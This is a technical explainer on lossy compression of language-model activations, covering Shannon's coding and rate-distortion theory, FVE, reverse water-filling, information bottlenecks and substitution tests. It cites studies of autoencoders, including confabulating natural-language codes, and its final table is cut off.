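# Lossy compression of model representations: size, fidelity and whether the original can be recovered

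## Compression, recovery and what counts as faithful

Data compression means writing information in fewer bits than the original. An encoder turns the original into a shorter code, and a decoder expands the code again. Lossless compression, as in a zip file, lets the decoder recover the original exactly, while lossy compression allows only an approximation but usually makes the code much smaller. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of a phone photo that would take up about 25 megabytes as raw pixels but takes up about 3 as a JPEG, with no difference that a casual viewer would see.

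Researchers now apply the same ideas to the working state of a language model, which consists of long lists of numbers. To store or read that state, they replace the lists with something smaller, such as a short list of numbers or a paragraph of English. The replacement is a code, and like a JPEG, it can be judged by how small it is and how much of the original can be recovered from it.

The theory behind those questions begins with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which describes communication as the problem of reproducing at one point, "either exactly or approximately", a message selected at another. Messages often have meaning, but Shannon treated it as irrelevant to the engineering problem, which is to design a system that works for any message in the set of possible messages.

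### Codes without loss

One of Shannon's examples is a source that draws each letter independently from a set of four. A code that ignores the letters' probabilities uses two bits per letter. Shannon's code gives shorter strings to the more common letters.

| Letter | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

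No codeword is the beginning of another, so the decoder can split a string of bits into codewords without separators. For example, 0100111 can only be split into 0, 10, 0, 111, which is ABAD. The average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

No lossless code for this source has a lower average. The limit is the source's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the letters and p is each letter's probability. Here H is exactly 1.75 bits. Entropy is zero when only one message is possible, and for four letters it peaks at 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. Shannon's source coding theorem establishes the limit in general. An encoder that works on long enough stretches of letters can get arbitrarily close to H bits per letter, but it cannot use fewer than H on average and still allow exact recovery.

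The reason is that nearly all the probability falls on a small fraction of the possible sequences. A thousand letters can form 4¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, which is 2²⁰⁰⁰, but the likely ones have about 500 As, 250 Bs and 125 each of C and D, and there are only about 2¹⁷⁵⁰ of those. Each can be given a number about 1,750 bits long. The remaining sequences get longer codes but occur too rarely to affect the average.

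The saving holds only on average. DDDD takes 12 bits under the table above and 8 bits under the plain two-bit code. Every lossless code that shortens some inputs lengthens others, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. For example, there are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. A program that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same code, and the decoder could not tell which was meant. In general, there are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. This argument doesn't depend on the compression method, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a zip program. Similar counting shows that fewer than one in 500 strings of any given length can shrink by ten bits or more.

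Real text and pictures can be compressed because they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and a good encoder gives them shorter codes. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested this with Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). The model compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, but random data grew slightly, to 100.8%.

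### What the decoder already holds

Arithmetic coding turns a language model into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that actually occurs, divides that part in the same way, and repeats until the message ends. With the four-letter source, B narrows the interval to 0.5 to 0.75, and an A after it narrows it to 0.5 to 0.625. Every number in that final interval begins 0.100 in binary, so 100 encodes BA, the same three bits as in the table. A decoder with the same probabilities repeats the divisions to recover the letters. A message of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor produces a shorter code.

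Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, computed these code lengths for 80 language models on 7,000 samples of text from July 2026, which were less likely than older text to be in the models' training data. The best model in their main table, Gemma-4-31B, had an average code length of 6.00% of the original size, with 3.16% on C++ code and 9.17% on English fiction. These figures exclude the space needed to store the model.

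A thought experiment shows how misleading such an omission can be. Suppose the decoder already stores a library of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) books, so twenty bits are enough to identify any one of them. The encoder sends a twenty-bit shelf number, and the decoder prints a novel of half a million characters, or four million bits. Recovery is exact and the ratio is 200,000 to 1, but the twenty bits only identify the book, and its text was already in the decoder. The counting argument still applies, so the scheme cannot encode a book outside the library, or a copy of the same novel with one comma moved.

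Shannon had already given an extreme case, the digits of π. A machine that prints them has zero entropy, and no channel is needed because a second machine can compute them at the receiving end. He added that this may be impractical, and that the sender can then treat the digits as random and send them at full length. Whether a short code is an achievement therefore depends on what the receiver already has and how much computing it can do.

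Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The ordinary compressor gzip, run on the whole file, reduced it to 32.3% of its original size. Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%, even though it processed the file in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. But its parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and counting them as part of the compressed file raises the figure to 1,408.9%. For Chinchilla 70B, the figure with parameters included is 14,008.3%. The gzip program is a few kilobytes at most, so including it leaves gzip's figure unchanged.

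*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) concedes in passing that, strictly, nobody can recover the text without the model's parameters, so their bits belong in the total. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* applies that rule, ranking programs by the size of a compressed Wikipedia file plus the size of the decompression program.

How strictly to count the decoder's size depends on the use, since a decoder only has to be stored once. At the rates above, Llama 2 7B saves about 23 percentage points over gzip, so the savings would exceed the size of its parameters after roughly 60 gigabytes of text. Delétang and colleagues also mention a middle way that they did not try, in which the sender and receiver each train the same model from scratch as the data arrive. The total size then includes the training script instead of the parameters. As in the π example, this replaces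 storage with computation, in this case a good deal of it. Leaving the parameters out is reasonable for Tan and colleagues, who want to know which model predicts best, but it would be badly misleading in a claim about disk space. The same question arises with codes for a model's internal state, where the decoder may be a whole language model.

### Activations and their reconstructions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each a block of arithmetic with its own learned parameters. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer and one position in the text. In a transformer, the standard design, each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Its value partway up the stack reflects what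 the model has computed so far at that position.

Exact recovery is an awkward standard for such vectors. Shannon observed that a continuous quantity can take infinitely many values, so an exact specification needs infinitely many binary digits. Computers round, which makes the cost finite: an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits in raw form. Much of that may go on final digits that make no difference to anything. Shannon's answer was to ask for recovery within a tolerance, measured by the average of some distance between the original and its reconstruction. That average error is the distortion, and the size of the code is the rate. (The smallest rate that can achieve a given distortion is the rate-distortion function.)

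Even the four-letter source shows the trade-off between rate and accuracy. If C and D share the codeword 11 and the decoder prints C for both, the rate drops from 1.75 bits per letter to 1.5, but the decoder gets one letter in eight wrong.

Researchers often use autoencoders for lossy compression of activations. An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder, usually both neural networks, trained together to reproduce the input from a restricted code. A sparse autoencoder must reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is a passage of text.

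The usual error measure is squared error. One subtracts the reconstruction from the original number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. The result depends on the scale of the activations, so a raw figure means little by itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

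FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Suppose an activation is a single number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5 or 7. The mean is 4 and the average squared distance from it is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Exact recovery takes two bits. A one-bit code records only "low" or "high", with the decoder outputting 2 or 6. Every reconstruction is off by 1, so the average squared error is 1 and the FVE is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The code therefore explains four fifths of the variance with half the bits needed for exact recovery. A decoder that always output 4 would score 0, and one that always output 8 would score −3.2. Negative values occur in practice, and as *Exploring generalization in NLAs* puts it, they mean a reconstruction worse than simply predicting the mean.

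Activations from one layer tend to resemble one another, so a decoder that ignores its code can still produce a fairly close reconstruction. FVE corrects for this by measuring reconstructions against the mean activation, but it doesn't show where the missing variance lies. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an FVE of 0.70 for an autoencoder for the model Qwen. The missing 0.30 could be noise, or it could include the detail an investigator was looking for.

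### Four questions about faithfulness

"Faithful" covers several different things in this field, and a result about one of them is easy to read as a result about another.

*Exact recovery* means that the decoder returns the original every time. It requires an injective encoder, one that never sends two different inputs to the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes a claim of this kind in its title. But an inverse can exist without anyone being able to find it. A good cipher, for example, is injective, yet a reader without the key can't recover the message. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes a strict mathematical definition of invertibility from a practical one. Under the strict definition, a map must be injective and must also reach every possible output, and the paper notes that typical language models contain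 operations that don't meet this definition. It adopts the practical definition, under which a model is invertible if someone can actually find a function that inverts it.

*Recovery within a bounded error* is the standard that JPEG meets, and FVE measures fidelity in this sense. The bound is usually on the average error, which can hide a consistent failure. For example, the code that merges C and D gets seven letters in eight right but every D wrong.

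To test for *same behaviour*, the experimenter replaces the original activation with the reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with what the model would otherwise have produced. Conklin judges the loss in lossy compression against a goal and a receiver. An MP3 suits the human ear, so it would probably discard the only information in a recording of a dog whistle. For an activation, the receiver is the rest of the model. A small squared error does not guarantee the same behaviour, since the code may have dropped a slight detail that later layers use, and a large error may do no harm if it affects only information they do not use.

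*Truth* applies only to codes that people can read as statements. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn an activation into a text description and then rebuild the activation from the description alone, with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. The training objective rewards accurate rebuilding but, as the researchers point out, does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They start training from summaries of real text and penalise drift, and the descriptions stay readable, but some of the claims in them are false. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions. A claim that the source contradicts or does not support is called a confabulation.

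A decoder can recover the original from a false description. If a library's encoder and decoder both file a whaling novel under "Cookery, volume 12", the decoder returns the right novel every time even though the label is wrong. A true description can also carry too little information for recovery. "This passage is in English" may be true of an activation's source text, but a decoder could rebuild very little of the activation from it.

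A claim that some code has recovered a model's internal state is incomplete unless it specifies the size of the code, the contents of the decoder and the standard of recovery. The rest of the discussion concerns how large a code must be for each kind of faithfulness, and whether any size is enough to ensure truth.

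## The smallest code for a given error

Merging C and D in the four-letter source cut the rate from 1.75 bits per letter to 1.5 and left one letter in eight wrong. Other codes achieve a lower rate with the same share of errors, and one can calculate how much lower without finding them. *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (Shannon, 1959) gives the method. It assigns a penalty to each pair of a true letter and a printed letter, and defines distortion as the average penalty. For each tolerated distortion D, the source has an "equivalent rate", R(D). Anyone who can accept that much distortion may treat the source as if it produced only R(D) bits per letter. R(D) is called the rate-distortion function, and it is defined using mutual information.

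### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With X for the original and X̂ for the reconstruction, it is

I(X; X̂) = H(X) − H(X | X̂)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the original, and H(X | X̂) is the average entropy that remains for someone who has the reconstruction. In the example where the code merges C and D, H(X) is 1.75 bits. A reader who receives A or B knows the original letter. One time in four the reader receives C, and the original is equally likely to be C or D, so one bit of entropy remains. H(X | X̂) is therefore 0.25 bits, and the mutual information is 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5 bits, the same as the code's rate.

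The rate-distortion function is a minimum:

R(D) = the smallest I(X; X̂) among all ways of reconstructing X with average distortion no greater than D

A "way of reconstructing" is a table of probabilities that gives, for each true letter, the chance of each printed letter. For the four-letter source with one letter in eight wrong, the minimum is about 1.01 bits, a third less than the merged code uses. The merged code concentrates its errors, so a printed A is always correct, while the best table spreads them so that every printed letter has a one in eight chance of being wrong. When a letter is wrong, the true letter is equally likely to be any of the other three. This leaves 0.74 bits of uncertainty about the true letter, the most that an error rate of one in eight permits. Subtracting that from the source's 1.75 bits gives the minimum of 1.01.

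### What the theorem promises

Shannon's theorem connects a table of probabilities to a code that can be stored on a disk. Cover and Thomas (1991) prove in *Elements of Information Theory* that at any rate above R(D), some code for long enough blocks of letters gets the average distortion as close to D as one likes, and that no code can do this at a rate below R(D).

Lecture slides from NYU describe a small code that shows why coding in blocks helps. The source is a fair coin, and the encoder takes seven flips at a time. The code keeps 16 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings, chosen so that every other string differs from exactly one of them in a single bit. The encoder sends the four-bit number of the nearest kept string. Each kept string stands for itself and seven others, so the decoder gets all seven flips right one time in eight and gets one flip wrong otherwise. On average, an eighth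 of all flips are wrong, at a rate of 4/7, or 0.57 bits per flip. Sending three flips in four and guessing the rest gives the same error rate but takes 0.75 bits per flip. The limit for this source at that error rate, R(1/8), is 0.46 bits per flip.

The same reasoning applies to longer blocks. A block of n letters has about 2^(n × H(X)) likely strings, and each reconstruction is within the tolerance of about 2^(n × H(X | X̂)) of them. Dividing the first number by the second gives the minimum number of reconstructions needed to cover all the likely strings, and labeling that many reconstructions takes about n × I(X; X̂) bits. When n is large, randomly chosen reconstructions cover nearly all the likely strings with only slightly more bits per letter than this minimum.

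The basic version of Shannon's theorem assumes that the letters are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the encoder and decoder share a codebook designed for it. Approaching Shannon's limit may require very long blocks. The theorem also sets no limit on computation. A code for 1,000 numbers at one bit each has a codebook of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and the encoder must find the nearest one. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2022) therefore distinguishes Shannon's curve from an operational one, which gives the best rate for compressors that someone could actually run, coding one sample at a time. The operational curve never lies below Shannon's. A working code for activations thus shows that its size is enough for the error it achieves, but not that a smaller code would fail.

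### The Gaussian case

For numbers rather than letters, the standard example is a source with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, and squared error as the distortion. If the source has variance σ², then

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

for any D up to σ². Above that the rate is zero, because a decoder that always outputs the mean already does well enough. An error of a quarter of the variance costs ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit per number, and an error of a hundredth costs ½ log₂ 100 = 3.32 bits. Each further bit divides the error by four, which engineers know as the "6 dB per bit" rule, as in TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling*.

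The proof in Cover and Thomas starts from the reconstruction error, whose mean square is D. A Gaussian has the greatest entropy of any error with that mean square, so the uncertainty about the source once the reconstruction is known is at most the entropy of a Gaussian with variance D. Subtracting this from the entropy of the source, a Gaussian with variance σ², gives a lower bound of ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. A suitable joint distribution of source and reconstruction reaches this bound exactly, so it is the minimum.

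The ratio D/σ² is the share of variance that the reconstruction misses, or 1 − FVE. The formula therefore converts an FVE into a number of bits:

R = ½ log₂(1/(1 − FVE))

| FVE | Bits per number | Bits for 4,096 independent numbers of equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.66 | about 2,710 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 4,096 |
| 0.80 | 1.16 | about 4,760 |
| 0.90 | 1.66 | about 6,800 |
| 0.99 | 3.32 | about 13,600 |

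The one-bit code for the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 had an FVE of 0.8, higher than the table's 0.75 for one bit. This is possible because the table assumes a Gaussian source, which needs the most bits of any source with the same variance to reach a given squared error. For other distributions, the formula gives an upper bound on the bits an ideal code would need.

An ideal code still has to encode many numbers together, in long blocks. With one bit for a single Gaussian number, the encoder does best by sending whether the number is above or below the mean, and the decoder then outputs a value 0.80 standard deviations from the mean on that side. According to Cover and Thomas, this leaves 0.3633 of the variance, for an FVE of 0.64, while long blocks would reach 0.75 at the same rate of one bit per number. They explain that coding each number separately divides a high-dimensional space with a rectangular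 grid, which fills the space inefficiently even when the numbers are independent.

### Sharing bits among directions

The right-hand column of the table assumes that all 4,096 numbers vary independently and by the same amount. In a real activation, the numbers are correlated and their variances differ widely. Principal component analysis rotates the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. Each new axis is a direction in the activation space with its own variance, and the encoder has to divide its bits among these directions.

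Take four directions with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. Because a bit divides an error by four, it removes most where the error is largest: 12 units from the direction with variance 16, but only 3 from the direction with variance 4. The best plan spends each fraction of a bit on whichever direction currently has the largest error, so the large errors come down to a common level. Cover and Thomas call this reverse water-filling. Directions with a variance above the water level get enough bits to bring their error down to it, and the others get none. At water level 1 the plan is:

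| Variance | Bits | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | ½ log₂ 16 = 2 | 1 |
| 4 | ½ log₂ 4 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **21.25** | **3** | **3.25** |

The FVE is 1 − 3.25/21.25, or about 0.85. Dividing the same three bits equally among the four directions would give only 0.65.

The code holds no information about the two small directions, so the decoder outputs a constant value for each. Doubling the code to six bits lowers the water level to 0.25 and raises the FVE to 0.95, but still no bits describe the smallest direction. If the model represents a fact along a low-variance direction, an investigator might therefore find no trace of it in a code with a high FVE.

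Reverse water-filling also requires the decoder to have the rotated axes. Describing them takes on the order of n² numbers for a vector of n numbers, far more than the vector itself. Harbuzova, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Price of universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit*, asked how much a decoder loses without them. They studied the compression of a language model's weights, which multiply its activations, and measured the error in the product. The activations therefore determine which directions of the weights should get bits. If all activations lay along one line, only the weights' component along that line would matter, and a tailored codebook would use every bit to encode it. They describe activations in language models as "notoriously low-rank", meaning that most of the variation lies in few directions, so tailoring can save many bits.

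Harbuzova and colleagues nevertheless found that one fixed codebook can serve every possible set of activation statistics, using at most 0.11 bits per number more than the best code tailored to each set, provided that the encoder has the statistics. The result assumes Gaussian weights, and the figure of 0.11 depends partly on a numerical search. Their proof shows that such a codebook exists but doesn't give a way to build it. In principle, then, a decoder can do without the axes if the code is slightly longer, but nobody has a practical format that achieves this.

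### What a decoder cannot restore

A more powerful decoder might seem able to make up for a poor code. The data processing inequality sets the limit. If Z is the code and the decoder computes X̂ from Z alone, then

I(X; X̂) ≤ I(X; Z)

The proof has two steps. First, the decoder makes its output from the code, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to the original, so the code and output together carry exactly as much information about the original as the code alone. Second, discarding the code can't increase that information, so the output alone carries at most as much as the code.

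Flierl's *Rate Distortion Theory* applies the inequality to encoding and decoding, treating them as two stages of data processing. A code of 100 bits has at most 100 bits of entropy, so nothing computed from it can contain more than 100 bits of information about the original. This holds whether the decoder is a lookup table or the largest language model. The inequality also proves the negative half of Shannon's theorem, since a reconstruction with distortion D needs at least R(D) bits of information about the original, and the code must carry all of them.

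A decoder can still produce more detail than the code contains. In the merged code, the codeword 11 stands for both C and D. Instead of always printing C, the decoder could toss a coin to choose between them. The output would then contain all four letters in their natural proportions, but one letter in eight would still be wrong, and the mutual information would stay at 1.5 bits. The decoder would place the Ds at random, using only its record of how often D occurs.

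Prior knowledge can also make the output more accurate. Suppose a code keeps the word "Eiffel" from a text but drops the next word. A decoder that fills in "Tower" will usually be right. The inequality permits this because "Eiffel" already carries information about the word that follows it. But the decoder will also print "Tower" if the text was about one of Eiffel's bridges, and a reader can't tell from the output that the guess is wrong.

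Squared error penalizes a decoder for inventing missing detail at random. If the decoder in the four-direction example filled the two empty directions with random values of the right variance instead of the mean, the error in those directions would double. The total error would rise from 3.25 to 4.5, and the FVE would fall from 0.85 to 0.79. But averages make dull pictures, so designers of image compressors often require realism as well. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) adds this requirement to the Gaussian problem as a second constraint, which keeps the distribution of the reconstructions close to that of the originals. At a fixed rate, the constraint makes the reconstructions look more like typical originals, but it can't raise the limit on how much they reveal about the particular original that was compressed.

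### Computing the curve

Few sources have a formula like the Gaussian one. For the rest, course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare replace the error limit with a price. Instead of minimising mutual information subject to a cap on distortion, one minimises

I(X; X̂) + λ × (average distortion)

where a larger λ makes errors more expensive. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds this minimum by iteration. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently devised such a method in 1972 for a related problem, the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information, and Blahut's paper also covered the rate-distortion function. His version for that function goes as follows:

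1. Choose λ, and start with any guess at how often the decoder should output each reconstruction, giving every one some chance.
2. For each original, multiply each reconstruction's frequency by 2 to the power −λ × distortion, then rescale the results to add up to 1. These are the probabilities of the reconstructions for that original. Common reconstructions and close ones get the most.
3. Average these probabilities over all the originals, weighted by how often each original occurs, to get new frequencies.
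4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then compute the mutual information and the average distortion. The two together are one point on the curve. Other values of λ give other points.

For the fair coin, let a wrong flip count as an error of 1 and set λ to log₂ 7, about 2.81. Both outputs start with frequency ½. Step 2 gives the correct output a weight of ½ and the wrong one a weight of ½ × 1/7, which rescale to 7/8 and 1/8. The frequencies stay at ½, so the method stops at once. An eighth of the flips are wrong, and the mutual information is 0.46 bits, the limit for the seven-flip code above.

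The method needs a list of every possible original with its probability. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, even rounding each number to one of two values would leave 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible originals to list.

### Learned compressors

Researchers who work with high-dimensional data train neural networks on much the same sum. Yang and colleagues write the objective as

rate + λ × distortion

and both terms are averages that one can estimate from samples. An encoder network turns each sample into a few numbers and rounds them. A probability model assigns each rounded code a probability p, and its cost is −log₂ p bits, the length that arithmetic coding would achieve. A decoder network produces the reconstruction, and training adjusts all three parts together. Most methods need a separate training run for each λ, so a measured curve is a row of separately trained compressors.

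The same sum appears in a kind of model that people usually train to generate data. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder assigns each input a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution into a probability distribution over possible inputs. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, showed that the standard training objective, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, is equal to minus the sum of a distortion and a rate. The distortion D is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the true input. The rate R is the average cost of specifying the code to a receiver who has only a general distribution over codes. If H is the entropy of the data, the mutual information between input and code lies between two quantities that one can estimate, up to the constant H:

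H − D ≤ I ≤ R

The ELBO depends only on the sum of rate and distortion, so a model with a high rate and low distortion can have the same ELBO as one with zero rate and high distortion. Alemi and colleagues put a weight β on the rate and trained one architecture on handwritten digits with several values of β. The figures are in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

| β | Rate | Distortion | Sum | Reconstructions |
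|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The same digit with different details |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128.4 | The same digit in the same style |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 160.8 | Nearly perfect in every pixel |

The models with weights of 1.10 and 1.00 have almost the same sum of rate and distortion, but the one with the weight of 1.10 ignores its input. Given an 8, it returned a 3. The digits it generates still look good, because a decoder can learn what digits look like without any information about the particular input. In a simpler experiment, the data contained 0.5 nats of information about a hidden variable. Standard training produced a code with a rate of 0.0002 nats, while training the same model to hit a target rate of 0.5 nats produced a rate of 0.4999 nats and recovered the hidden variable almost perfectly. Alemi and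 colleagues therefore recommend reporting rate and distortion separately.

D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, measured such a curve by training variational autoencoders at 14 capacities between 50 and 5,000 nats. The models learned only to reconstruct images, each showing between 1 and 50 black squares. Reconstruction error fell as capacity rose, and so did the error of a linear formula that estimated the number of squares from the code. At low capacities, the formula consistently underestimated the number of squares in crowded images.

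Most learned compressors lose efficiency by rounding each number separately. For Gaussian data at high rates, the loss is 1.53 decibels, or about a quarter of a bit per number. Rounding also has no useful gradient, so designers train with random noise in its place, and the system they run differs slightly from the one they trained. *SoftBinary Coding* (Ozyilkan, Sriramu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a code made of random bits. Its encoder network outputs a probability for each bit, and the encoder draws the bit at random with that probability. The decoder forms a provisional version of the bits from their average probabilities and random numbers it shares with the encoder. The encoder then sends a compressed list of corrections. A bit that depends little on the input rarely needs correcting, so it adds almost nothing to the compressed size.

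Ozyilkan and colleagues mix the bits in blocks of 2²³ (about 8.4 million), which brings the number of bits needed for the corrections close to the mutual information. On Gaussian data, their compressor came closer to Shannon's limit than trellis-coded quantisation, the standard practical method for decades. So far they have tried it only on sources with few dimensions, because the resources needed for training grow quickly with the number of dimensions.

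## What the error measure keeps and discards

A compressor that reaches Shannon's limit is optimal only for the error measure its designer chose. The rate-distortion function takes that measure as given, and a different measure leads to a different code. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, call this the main problem with rate-distortion theory, since "an arbitrary choice of the distortion function is in fact an arbitrary feature selection". In their example of speech, a transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave and keeps every word, but it loses the voice, so it is useless for identifying the speaker.

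### Squared error can drop what matters

Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates. One, the wide coordinate, follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 99. The other, the narrow coordinate, is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. The later layers use only the narrow coordinate to predict whether the next word is "yes" or "no". They give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the narrow coordinate is +1 and 0.1 when it is −1. The narrow coordinate is never 0 in a real activation, but a decoder might output 0 for it, and the model would then give "yes" a probability of 0.5.

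| What the code keeps | Bits | FVE | Probability of the word the original favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide coordinate only | 3.3 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Narrow coordinate only | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

Under reverse water-filling, a code that minimises squared error allocates no bits to the narrow coordinate until the error in the wide one has fallen to 1, which takes ½ log₂ 99 = 3.3 bits. At that point the decoder still outputs 0 for the narrow coordinate. The total error is only 2 out of a variance of 100, but the predictions are no better than chance. The one-bit code reproduces every prediction exactly, even though its FVE is close to zero.

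Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that when a sparse autoencoder is trained on squared error, a feature's effect on that error may have little to do with its importance to the model's predictions. They also found a direction in a real model that mattered little to the output but that an autoencoder trained on squared error had preserved faithfully.

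### Putting the reconstruction back

The obvious alternative is to measure the model's behaviour with a substitution test, which replaces the activation with its reconstruction. There are two common ways to score the resulting change in the model's predictions.

Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is also the average number of bits per token that arithmetic coding would need. The *cross-entropy increase* is the cross-entropy with the reconstruction minus that with the original activation. Suppose that in the two-coordinate example the favoured word comes next nine times in ten. The original model then has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits. With the wide-only code, its cross-entropy is 1 bit, an increase of 0.53 bits.

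The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares the two sets of predictions directly:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

Here p is the probability the original model gives to a token, q is the probability after the substitution, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The sum is zero only if the two sets of predictions are identical. For the wide-only code, it is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. Swapping p and q changes the result to 0.74 bits.

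The two scores agree here only because the text follows the model's own probabilities. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely in every case, the original model would be overconfident, with a cross-entropy of 1.74 bits. The wide-only code would lower that to 1 bit, so the increase in cross-entropy would be −0.74 bits, while the KL divergence would still be 0.53 bits. KL divergence is closer to what "faithful" means for a code, because it measures whether the model behaves differently after the substitution rather than whether it performs worse.

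A low score on either measure doesn't prove that the model reached its prediction in the same way. Braun and colleagues trained autoencoders to match the model's output and found that activations in later layers strayed much further from the originals than with ordinary training. The substituted model may therefore have reached similar predictions through a different computation. To address this, they also penalised squared error in the later layers.

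An average KL divergence can hide rare errors, as an average squared error can. If the model used the narrow coordinate in only one text in a thousand, the wide-only code would have an average KL divergence of about 0.0005 bits. An experimenter whose test texts included no such case would measure zero.

### Keeping only what predicts a target

Tishby and colleagues avoid choosing an error measure by choosing a target instead. Let X be the original, Z the code and Y the thing to predict. The information bottleneck is the code that minimises

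I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

The first term is the information the code keeps about the original, and the second is the information it carries about the target. When β is zero, the best code sends every original to the same codeword. As β grows, the code keeps more detail.

The solution has the same form as step 2 of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The chance of assigning an original to a codeword falls exponentially with the distortion, which here is the KL divergence between the predictions of Y from the original and those from the codeword. This measure follows from the decision to preserve information about Y, and Tishby and colleagues did not specify it in the problem.

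When Y is the next word, the bottleneck keeps the narrow coordinate in the two-coordinate example and can discard the wide one. Two activations with the same narrow coordinate lead to the same prediction, so the KL divergence between their predictions is zero and the code can merge them, however far apart they are on the wide coordinate. One bit is enough to keep all 0.53 bits of information the activation holds about the next word.

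Choosing the target still means choosing what to keep. A bottleneck for speech discards the voice if the target is the transcript, and may discard most of the words if the target is the speaker's identity. Someone who compresses data for later study often doesn't know the target yet.

Dubois, Bloem-Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, worked out how many bits would serve a whole family of tasks. They assume that one can sort the inputs into classes so that no task in the family distinguishes between members of the same class. For example, the family might contain every question about a picture whose answer stays the same if the picture is rotated. Let M(X) be the label of the class that X belongs to. If the best possible predictor for each task may lose at most δ bits of accuracy, measured by cross-entropy, by working from the code instead of the original,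 the smallest rate is

Rate(δ) = H(M(X)) − δ

for any δ up to H(M(X)), and zero beyond that. The reason is that naming the class is itself one of the tasks, and the hardest. A code that supports it supports all the others. An appendix to *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* extends the result for δ = 0 to other common measures of predictive loss.

The savings can be large. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits, but if no task depends on the order of the flips, the number of heads is enough, and its entropy is about 6 bits. Dubois and colleagues also trained compressors on this principle. For handwritten digits with random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, theirs needed 48 bits per digit in one comparison, against 130 for a standard neural compressor. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they report a rate more than 1,000 times lower than JPEG's with no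 loss of classification accuracy. They treated images as equivalent if they would have the same caption, so the code doesn't need to keep anything a caption would leave out. The guarantee covers only the chosen family, so a code that discards rotation can't be used later to tell which way up a digit was.

### Large errors with the same answers

Heidari, Tavakoli and Kannala (2026), in *Compressing AI Traffic*, ran a substitution test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about videos. One part of the model turns the video into vectors called visual tokens, and a language model reads them together with the question. The researchers compressed all the vectors that pass between the two parts with a standard codec that needs no training, then decoded them and passed the result to the language model. They scored it on 100 multiple-choice questions from the Video-MME benchmark. The original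 vectors use 16 bits per number, and the table converts the reported compression percentages into the same unit.

| Reduction in size | Bits per number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.74 |
| 87.41% | 2.01 | 0.74 |
| 94.09% | 0.95 | 0.76 |
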